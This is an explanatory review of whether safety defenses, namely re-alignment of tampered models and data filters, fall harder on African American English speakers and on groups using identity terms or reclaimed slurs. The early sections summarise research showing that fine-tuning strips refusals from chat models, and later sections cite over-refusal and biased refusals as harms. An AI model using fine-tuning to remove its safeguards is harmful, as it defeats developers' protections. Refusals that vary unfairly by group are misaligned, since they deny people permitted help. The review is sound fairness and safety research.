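# Do defenses that restore or protect AI safety training cost some dialects and marginalized groups more than others?

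## What the defenses do and whose language is at stake

A large language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of abusive language. In safety training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or rewards the answers that people prefer, until it declines requests such as how to commit a robbery. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, which fits the model to one job, such as answering a company's customers. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public. For models that stay on a company's servers, *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes a usual arrangement in which the customer uploads a file of examples and the provider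 fine-tunes the model on them without repeating the expensive safety training, assuming that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often weakens its safety training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before this training, the model refused to explain how to rob a bank. Afterwards, its answer opened with "Plan the heist". The same amount of training on school mathematics problems left the refusal in place. The experiment covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, and in 84 of them compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Datasets of general instructions accounted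 for most of the increase, while mathematics and medical exam questions, with one exception, had little effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on just 100 harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%.

All of that happened by accident, but someone who wants a model without refusals can also mix harmful examples into the data. Tampering means any change to a released model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, that weakens the model's safety behavior, whether or not that was the intent.

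### Repair and prevention

Re-alignment is further training, or direct editing of weights, that brings safe behavior back to a tampered model. Guo and colleagues needed only a few safety examples to restore refusals. A data filter is a rule or classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) that removes documents from pretraining data or from a fine-tuning dataset. It keeps certain material away from the model in the first place, so that later tampering achieves less. The label "safety restoration defense" covers both methods, although a filter doesn't restore anything.

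Developers filter both pretraining data and the datasets that users upload for fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers run classifiers over uploaded datasets and reject any that contain too much flagged content. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a finer filter that scores each example separately and discards those that would make the model more compliant, even when they look harmless.

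Where a filter is applied matters for the people whose writing is in the data. A pretraining filter determines what the model reads during pretraining, which affects every later user. An upload filter limits what a particular customer may teach the model. For example, if a youth organization uploaded its members' messages to help a chatbot understand them, an upload filter would screen those messages.

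### Dialect, identity terms and reclaimed slurs

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people (Deas, Vente and colleagues, *Data Caricatures*, 2025). Other names for it are African American Language, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Ebonics. Studies compare it with the variety used in schoolbooks and encyclopedias, which they call White Mainstream English or Standard American English (Mainstream English for short). The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called AAE "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

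One example is habitual "be". "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now, according to APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on the variety. Mainstream English needs an adverb to make this distinction. Another example is the zero copula, the omission of "is" or "are", as in "He nice". Speakers follow rules when they drop the verb. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a guide built around recordings of speakers, notes that "You going" is possible for "You're going", but "I coming over" is not, because speakers never drop "am".

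In one of those recordings, a speaker praises someone's gentle manner: "He don't yell at you or nothing. He nice." A system based on keywords would flag "yell at you", and a system that learned what good writing looks like from encyclopedias would count several apparent mistakes. Multiple negation is also common in other vernacular dialects, and white Southerners drop "are" too, although ORAAL treats the omission of "is" as particular to AAE. A filter that reacted to nonstandard grammar would therefore flag speakers well beyond the group that most studies examine.

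AAE is also not the same as slang or swearing. People of all ages speak it, and APiCS Online suggests that early research helped give the public a different impression by emphasizing adolescent boys in inner cities. A classifier may react to a message's profanity, its grammar, or both, so a study has to separate the two effects before attributing a result to dialect.

An identity term is a word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". These words often appear in harmless sentences, such as "My gay uncle is coming to dinner". Yet early versions of Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring how toxic a comment is, rated comments as more toxic when they contained "Black", "Muslim" or "gay". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, attributes this to training data in which such words appeared mostly in abuse. Language models can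 make the same error when a post contains no identity term. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation by language models, includes a harmless post whose writer says that "coming out to my parents was the hardest thing" and also the most freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not. We can't tell from one post how often this happens.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group now use without hostility, are a harder case. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) separates uses that express pride in belonging to the group from those that express camaraderie within it. A woman who texts an old friend "happy birthday, bitch" is being affectionate, but checking her words against a list of insults can't distinguish her message from a hostile one. Queer slang has also turned one misogynistic slur into a word for something superb.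 *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of such slang, suggests that toxicity classifiers may still read the word in its mainstream sense.

Here, though, the right answer is sometimes unclear to people too. When Chance and colleagues asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing a slur aimed at their own community, agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is complete agreement. The posts were short, and the annotators did not know who had written them. So a filter can be plainly wrong about "He nice", but members of the community would disagree about some of its decisions on reclaimed slurs.

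### What a group can lose

A defense can leave a group worse off in at least five ways.

- Filters and classifiers flag its harmless speech. The usual measure is the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that a system marks as harmful. On reclaimed slurs this problem has outlived the older tools. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight current language models and moderation systems, found that none reliably agreed with community judgment, and saw the worst results on language that Black communities had reclaimed.
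- The model refuses its harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.
- The model handles its language worse. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rises for that group's writing.
- Its members get less protection. A model may miss a threat in their dialect, or agree to write abuse about them that it would decline to write about others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found refusals that varied in this way with the gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion of the target.
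- Its texts go missing from training data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines one blocklist of sexual vocabulary that removes any document containing a listed term, whatever the context, and such lists take out sex education and queer writing along with pornography.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that over-flagging and under-protection share a cause, which is that systems judge the surface of a text rather than what it does. If so, lowering a filter's sensitivity for a dialect spares its speakers some false alarms but also leaves them less protected from real abuse. The paper acknowledges that the link is mostly inferred, since the evidence on false alarms comes largely from English dialects and the evidence on missed harm from languages with little training data. In its own test of five open systems in eleven languages, one system both over-flagged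 and under-protected the same language. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found both problems among the safety filters of image generators. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English about 28 percentage points more often than their Standard American English counterparts, while another caught about two points fewer of the harmful prompts when they were in dialect.

A gap between groups may be older than the defense, so these losses don't count against a defense merely because they exist. The disparate cost is the extra loss that a defense causes one group, compared with a reference group, beyond any existing gap. Suppose a tampered model refuses 4% of harmless requests in AAE and 2% of the same requests in Mainstream English, and re-alignment raises these rates to 9% and 4%. The gap has grown from two points to five, so the disparate cost is three points. The question is whether re-alignment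 and data filters impose such a cost on speakers of AAE and other dialects, and on groups whose identity terms and reclaimed slurs superficially resemble abuse.

### Grounds for suspicion, and for doubt

These defenses may cost some groups more than others because each one starts from somebody's examples of what is harmful. *Surgery* (2026), a method for keeping fine-tuning safe, assumes that the provider already has one set of harmful prompts with safe answers and another with harmful answers, and points to public collections as a source for both. *DataShield* also starts from harmful prompts, each paired with one answer that complies and one that refuses. It averages the model's internal activity over the compliant answers and subtracts the average for the refusals, which gives a direction that represents compliance. It then scores each example in the user's dataset by how far it would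 push the model in that direction, and removes the examples with high scores. For their pretraining filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list suspect terms from a collection of biology documents, and trained a classifier partly on experts' labels.

These recipes don't refer to dialect, but bias against some dialects could still enter through the examples. Annotators and classifiers have a record of marking African American English (AAE) and identity terms as toxic. If the people or models that supplied the examples did the same, a defense would carry that bias into the model's weights or the selection of its training data. A platform can quickly loosen a toxicity classifier that is too strict by changing its threshold, but undoing a pretraining filter requires training the model again.

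But the examples differ in subject, and a defense aimed at weapons knowledge can leave everyday speech alone. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* looks for documents with two or more technical terms, such as "pathogen", so a sentence like "He don't yell at you or nothing" would not trigger it. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering gives lasting protection only against knowledge of this precise kind. A model can be toxic or willing to comply without any special facts, and filtering out examples of such behavior has not consistently made models more resistant to tampering. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the filters with the best record against tampering differ from those with the bad record on dialect. Some overlap is still possible, because the biology filter erred on the side of removing too much, and a gay health group's pages on HIV might well use virology terms.

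Re-alignment may not need to teach a model much about what counts as harm, because fine-tuning can leave that knowledge intact. Cao and colleagues trained a simple detector to tell harmful from harmless requests by the original model's internal states, then applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the detector still scored at least 0.9987, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning had changed the model's state just before it began to answer. If re-alignment only reconnects the existing distinction between harmful and harmless requests to refusal, any bias against dialect in that distinction would return at roughly its old size. That bias would harm speakers of the dialect, but the repair would not have created the disparity. This is conjecture for now. The test requests came from AdvBench,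 HarmBench, Dolly and Alpaca, standard collections that were not built to sample dialects, so the near-perfect score doesn't show whether the detector would classify a harmless request in AAE as harmless.

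## Annotation and classifier studies: harmless speech marked as toxic

The collections that Cao and colleagues used can't show how their detector treats harmless AAE. Researchers have directly tested how toxicity classifiers, an older kind of tool, treat harmless AAE, identity terms, and reclaimed slurs.

A toxicity classifier scores how rude, hateful or offensive a text is. To build one, a developer collects posts, pays people to label them, and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The labels don't include the reason a post is toxic, so training raises the weight of whatever features tend to occur in posts labeled toxic. A harmless feature that often occurs in those posts will therefore raise a text's score, just as a threat does.

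Annotation bias, in which labelers misread what they see, can lead a model to treat harmless language as toxic. In the African American English (AAE) sentence "I saw his ass yesterday", "his ass" means "him". If labelers who don't know this mark such sentences as offensive, the model learns to penalize the construction. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API gave that sentence a toxicity score of 95% and gave "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

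Sampling bias can also lead a classifier to mark harmless speech as toxic, even when every label is correct. This can happen if too many of the collected comments containing "gay" are abusive. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists sampling bias, wrong labels, and the makeup of a site's users as possible sources of bias against identity terms. Adding harmless examples can balance a skewed sample but won't correct wrong labels.

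### African American English

Sap and colleagues studied two collections of labeled tweets that many hate speech researchers use. The smaller one has about 25,000 tweets, which its compilers found by searching for terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate words. The larger has about 100,000. Neither includes dialect labels, so the researchers used a program that estimates how likely a tweet is to be in AAE based on its vocabulary. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

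Those correlations could arise if the AAE tweets in the collections really were ruder, but the false positive rates are harder to explain that way. The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets not used in training. Among tweets the labelers had judged harmless, the classifier trained on the smaller collection marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier trained on the larger collection marked 26.0% of the AAE tweets and 4.5% of the white-aligned tweets as abusive.

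These rates may be too low or too high. If the labelers were too harsh on AAE, the tweets they labeled harmless were probably the mildest, and the classifier's error rate across all harmless AAE tweets would probably be higher. But the smaller collection came from a search for hate terms, so even its harmless tweets are likely to contain provocative words, and the 46.3% is not an estimate for everyday messages.

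A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed the problem and concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly, but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. This is probably because so many of the AAE tweets were labeled "offensive" that a model could usually match the labelers by calling most of them offensive.

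Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two collections. In a set of 56 million tweets with estimated dialects, AAE tweets were more than twice as likely as white-aligned ones to be labeled "offensive" or "abusive". In another set, from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, there was no need to guess from vocabulary, and tweets by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive". The smaller gap makes sense, since many African Americans don't use AAE in every tweet, or at all. Nobody had labeled the tweets in either set for toxicity, so both comparisons depend on the assumption that neither group's tweets are ruder on average.

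The pattern appears in more than one dataset and with more than one set of labelers. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including the two above. They then compared 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly write in black-aligned language with 14.5 million by people who mostly write in white-aligned language. The table gives one result per dataset.

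| Who labeled the training tweets | Label | Black-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (the smaller collection above) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Crowdworkers (the larger collection above) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
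| A team of researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Nine of the study's eleven comparisons showed significantly higher rates for black-aligned tweets. One showed no difference, and one, for racism, showed lower rates for black-aligned tweets, with rates well below 1%.

A few words explain much of this. The n-word variant ending in "-a", which African Americans typically use without hostility, appears in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing it, most gaps shrank and a few reversed. For example, the classifier from the smaller collection marked 57.8% of these black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. A higher rate for white-aligned tweets makes sense here, since the word is more likely to be hostile when an outsider uses it.

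Among tweets containing "bitch", though, one gap widened. The classifier from the larger collection called 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. Single keywords therefore don't explain the whole disparity. The rest could reflect grammar, other vocabulary or real differences in content, which the study can't separate because it had no independent labels for which tweets were abusive. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) sorted the larger collection's tweets by topic and found that some topics strongly associated with AAE were also disproportionately labeled as abusive.

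Annotation bias and sampling bias can also reinforce each other. According to Davidson and colleagues, AAE is overrepresented in the smaller collection because some Hatebase terms common among AAE speakers were also more common on Twitter than the other terms on the list. The search returned too many AAE tweets, and the labelers then marked most of the tweets it returned as offensive.

### What labelers know and what they believe

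If labelers misjudge African American English because they don't recognize it, telling them what they are reading should change their answers. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets, and had five people judge each tweet under each of three conditions. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect and were told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The rest were asked to consider the author's likely race.

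When workers saw only the text, 42.5% of their judgments on AAE tweets were that the tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were prompted to think about race. Workers said less often that a tweet offended them personally. The race prompt lowered that share from 26.9% to 18.0%, while the dialect information made no significant difference.

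So some of the "offensive" labels on AAE came from missing context. It is less clear how many were wrong, because the researchers deliberately included tweets that earlier labelers had called hateful or abusive, and some of those surely were. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the workers, three quarters of whom were white, may also have softened their answers to avoid looking prejudiced.

Labelers' own attitudes seem to matter little to how they rate AAE. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated fifteen posts: five anti-Black, five in AAE without swearing, and five with swearing that were neither anti-Black nor in AAE. They then answered questions about their politics and beliefs. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also rated the AAE posts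 as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No attitude significantly predicted whether someone found the AAE posts offensive, and Black and white participants did not differ reliably.

A second experiment, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, gave somewhat stronger results. Conservative participants found AAE posts more offensive and more racist, especially those with the "-a" variant of the n-word. But many of these posts contained swearing or slurs, so participants may have been reacting to those words rather than to the dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites this research as evidence that the same labelers overrate the toxicity of a dialect and underrate abuse of its speakers. The evidence is good for the second claim but thin for the first.

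Developers can't count on removing the bias by recruiting more Black labelers, although the evidence compares labelers by race and not by whether they speak AAE. Recruiting activists doesn't guarantee it either, since the classifier trained on activists' labels marked black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. Giving labelers information about the dialect and the author did change their labels in the one experiment that tried it.

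### Identity terms

A classifier can mark harmless sentences containing identity terms as toxic even when its training labels are correct. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google sister company, had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia pages where editors discuss articles. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in 0.5% of comments overall.

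About 9.6% of the comments in the researchers' test sample were toxic. If the training data had the same share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). A model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not on that data. The sampling bias varies widely between terms. The same calculation gives 19% for "Muslim" and 11% for "black", a word with many other uses.

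Slides from Data Council, a data engineering conference, report the toxicity scores such a classifier gave to ordinary statements. It scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82 and a dictionary-style definition of a Muslim at 0.46.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues wrote toxic and harmless sentence templates and inserted a range of identity terms, which produced 77,000 test sentences. They calculated the false positive rate over the whole set (FPR) and for each term t (FPRₜ), then added up the differences:

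False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The sum is zero if the classifier makes false alarms equally often for every term. The researchers then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the most affected terms harmlessly. They also balanced the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. The sum fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, and the classifier's general performance hardly changed. Adding the same number of random passages raised the sum slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not from more data.

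These results concern whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Someone attacking gay people uses the word "gay", while a gay person writing about football usually doesn't. A group whose name triggers false alarms is harmed most when its members write about themselves or others write about them neutrally. A dialect speaker, by contrast, can trigger a false alarm when writing about any subject.

### Reclaimed slurs

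Reclaimed slurs pose both difficulties, because they name a group and also mark the speaker as a member. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective API. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a significant number of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Dias Oliva and colleagues attribute the scores to "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that queer people exchange to help them cope with hostility from outside. Perspective API probably scored the drag queens too high and the white nationalists too low, since a racist argument in polite words can get a low score.

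*HateCheck* (2020) is a collection of short sentences written to test hate speech detectors. Some use slurs that Black people, gay people and women have reclaimed, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The researchers asked acquaintances from each group whether these examples were realistic and not hateful, and the acquaintances approved every one. All four systems in the original test, two of them commercial, labeled most of the reclaimed-slur sentences as hateful, with accuracy between roughly 18% and 40%. The commercial systems did worst.

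The same four systems handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* plausibly suggests that this is because ordinary text contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. A system can therefore learn to tolerate profanity in general and still penalize the words that particular communities use among themselves.

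Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, also varied who was assumed to have written each post. They took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, removed the slur from each to make 109 templates, and inserted eight other slurs in turn to build a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. Two of six gender-queer annotators judged each combination of template and slur, first as if someone the slur targets had written it and then as if an outsider had.

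The annotators found 15.5% of the posts harmful if an insider had written them and 82.4% if an outsider had. They agreed closely when they assumed an insider had written the posts, scoring 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the study by Chance and colleagues, where annotators didn't know the author, agreement was at most 0.21. The studies differ in other ways, including the definition of harm that Dorn and colleagues supplied, but much of the disagreement over reclaimed slurs may come from annotators making different assumptions about who is speaking.

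Dorn and colleagues then tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, and three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. For posts by insiders, no model's precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) was higher than 0.4, so at least six out of ten flags were mistakes. GPT-3.5 with basic instructions reached only 0.18. Flagging every post would have scored almost as high, at 0.155, because 15.5% of the posts were harmful.

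Telling the language models that an insider had written the post helped only a little. Adding four examples, each with a written explanation, helped more, raising Llama 2's precision from 0.19 to 0.40. Precision was lower still, at no more than 0.19, when the text itself made clear that the writer was an insider, as with "some of us". That result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because few of those posts were harmful, which automatically lowers precision.

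Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had already scored as highly toxic, so Detoxify was bound to do badly, and the other models may make similar mistakes. The models' error rate on a random sample of queer people's tweets would presumably be lower. But the selection doesn't explain why the two toxicity classifiers missed more than half of the harmful posts written by outsiders.

### Newer systems

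All of those models are now old, and better ones may no longer have this problem. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested this by running five open systems on the HateCheck sentences: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The guard models, all from 2025, are PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard.

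The harmless sentences resembled hate speech and included neutral mentions of a group, replies that quote an insult to condemn it, friendly swearing and reclaimed slurs. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or swearing. The last column of the table gives the probability that a system scored a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance.

| System | Harmless English sentences flagged | Hateful English sentences missed | Ranking score |
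|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The guard models are clearly better than the keyword list at telling hate from harmless sentences that resemble it. The larger Qwen3Guard makes fewer errors of both types than the smaller one, but it still flagged a quarter of the harmless sentences. PolyGuard had the best ranking score and the most false alarms, which suggests that its cutoff is too strict for this material. A higher cutoff would let more harmless sentences through but would also miss more hate. Human annotators scored 0.99 on a comparable measure, but that score is artificially high because HateCheck includes only English sentences on which most annotators agreed.

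The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, compared with between about 60% and 82% for the four systems in the original HateCheck test. That is slow progress for five years, especially since the test sentences are public and some may be in the newer models' training data. The result also agrees with what Chance and Chang found for current systems.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, the guard models' developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so a hate speech test falls outside their intended task. It may be reasonable for a guard model to be stricter about a quoted insult than a social network would be. Second, Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq AB, which sells detection of harmful behavior, and Kingston advises it. They declare this interest, but they also argue for the company's own approach,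 which is to judge messages by what they do rather than by their vocabulary. They tested no product of their own, used public sentences and released the output for every case, so others can check the figures.

The test also compared eleven languages without comparing AAE with Mainstream English, and this gap matters more here than the other two. It shows that recent guard models flag many harmless sentences that resemble hate, but not whether they do so more often when the writer uses AAE.

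### Can better data remove the bias?

Developers often reply that the data causes these errors and that good data or a debiasing method will fix them. Their case is strong for identity terms. Dixon and colleagues removed more than a quarter of the measured disparity with 4,620 passages that needed no hand labeling. Later methods that randomly hide words from a classifier during training have also reduced false alarms on terms such as "gay" without lowering accuracy. Deleting the identity terms from the text did not help.

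Dialect is a harder case. Dixon and colleagues could list the affected words and look for harmless uses of them in an encyclopedia, but AAE has no short list of words, and encyclopedias contain little of it. A developer could add ordinary AAE tweets to the training data instead, but this will strengthen the bias if labelers misread the dialect and mark the tweets as offensive. In experiments with automated debiasing, relabeling the tweets weakened the association between AAE and toxicity more than methods that kept the original labels did. The experiment with dialect information suggests that better labels are possible, but somebody has to pay for them, and the two collections that Sap and colleagues examined contain about 125,000 tweets.

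Relabeling can't fix the errors on reclaimed slurs if the classifier is given only the text. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, annotators judged many of the same posts harmful or harmless depending on whether the author belonged to the group the slur targets. A classifier without that information has to give the post the same score in both cases, so it will either flag harmless posts by group members or miss harmful ones by outsiders. A social network may have some information about who is speaking to whom, but a developer filtering billions of web pages usually doesn't, and collecting such information about people's sexuality or race would create a new danger for these groups.

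A larger model can use more of the clues in a text, but the benefit varies between groups of users. Sabadin and colleagues compared a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard in eleven languages. In nine of them, the larger version was far better at separating hate from harmless sentences. In Arabic it was barely better, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it was no better. It is not known whether English dialects follow the same pattern.

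### From a false alarm to a defense

Every result so far concerns the output of a classifier. None of these researchers used their classifiers to select training data for a language model or to repair one, so the studies don't show how either use would affect a model. The false positive rates don't directly measure harm to a dialect or group, because that harm depends on what the developer does with the flags.

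Davidson and colleagues' first classifier marked 17.3% of black-aligned and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as offensive. If a developer used it as a pretraining filter and deleted every flagged tweet, 82.7% of the black-aligned and 93.5% of the white-aligned tweets would remain. Although the classifier flags black-aligned tweets 2.7 times as often, the filter would reduce the ratio of black-aligned to white-aligned tweets by only about 12%. Only an experiment on the model can establish whether training on the remaining tweets would make it handle AAE noticeably worse.

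An upload filter could turn the same rates into a much larger difference. Suppose a provider rejects any fine-tuning dataset in which the classifier flags more than 10% of the examples. It would accept a typical sample of the white-aligned tweets but reject all of a typical sample of the black-aligned tweets, including those the classifier didn't flag.

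## Corpus audits: whose text the filters remove

How much a biased filter changes a corpus depends on the text it filters, so several research teams have run pretraining filters on real web pages and counted what the filters removed. Most of the pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora.

### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word blocklist, which in its strictest form removes a whole document for a single match.

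Developers can also turn a toxicity classifier into a filter by deleting any text it scores above a cutoff. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (*Dolma*, 2024) trained two such classifiers on labeled forum comments, one to detect hate and the other obscene abuse, and used them to clean an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Both score individual sentences, so the rest of a page stays in the corpus.

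To build a quality classifier, a developer chooses reference texts that count as good, such as Wikipedia articles, and trains a program to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. The developer then drops the pages that resemble the references least, whether or not they are harmful. Other quality filters use the perplexity of a small model trained on Wikipedia, or simple rules such as a minimum length. Quality filters matter here because they could penalize nonstandard grammar even on a harmless page about gardening, and developers often run them alongside safety filters.

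To audit a filter, researchers sort documents into groups, run the filter, and calculate what share of each group's documents it removed. Sorting is the hard part because few web pages give their author's background. Some researchers use a program that guesses dialect from vocabulary. Others rely on what site owners write about themselves, or sort sentences by whom they mention, as *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* does with gender identities and world regions. These methods measure different losses, since removing documents in African American English takes away people's own writing, while removing sentences about women changes the text about them in a model's training data.

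### The C4 blocklist

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Google researchers made C4 from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl and used it to train the T5 language models. C4 leaves out every document that contains a word on a blocklist, which began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, among them the "-a" variant of the n-word.

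Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, which held 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. Longer documents are more likely to be removed because they have more words that could match. If one sentence in a hundred contained a listed word, a five-sentence page would have a 5% chance of removal and a fifty-sentence page a 39% chance.

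Much of the removed text was not obscene. When the researchers grouped 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates how likely a document is to be written in each of four varieties of English, and labeled each document with the most likely variety.

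| Label | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Documents with the AAE label therefore disappeared almost seven times as often as those with the white-aligned label.

For identity terms, the researchers did not report removal rates. They searched for 22 patterns, covering gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calculated how strongly each one went together with removal:

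PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / ( P(term) × P(removal) ) ]

This score, called pointwise mutual information, is zero if documents with the term are removed at the average rate, and positive if they are removed more often. The highest scores belonged to words for sexual orientation: "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual". That "heterosexual" scored so high suggests the list was catching talk about sex in general, not only talk about minorities.

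Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". About 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. In this small sample, the list mostly removed the text it was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

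### Testing the figure for African American English

Deas and colleagues later counted AAE documents in 12 open corpora, including C4 with and without its blocklist. They used the same dialect program.

| | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents labeled AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |
| All documents | about 395 million | about 365 million | 8% |

This is a little below the 42% that Dodge and colleagues found, perhaps because the two teams selected documents slightly differently. In both counts, filtering removed AAE documents several times as often as the average document. Their share of the corpus fell by about a third, from 0.113% to 0.077%.

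These figures depend on the dialect labels, which are poor. The dialect program was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race and ethnicity, and web pages differ from tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE, all with some training in linguistics, to look for features of the dialect in C4 documents that the program had labeled AAE.

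| Program's probability that the text is AAE | Documents in C4 | Share in which speakers found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The program did worst on the pages to which it gave the highest probabilities. Many of these pages were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as "Lil Wayne", which are common in tweets by AAE speakers but contain no AAE grammar. Across all five rows, weighted by document count, speakers found AAE features in about 42% of documents.

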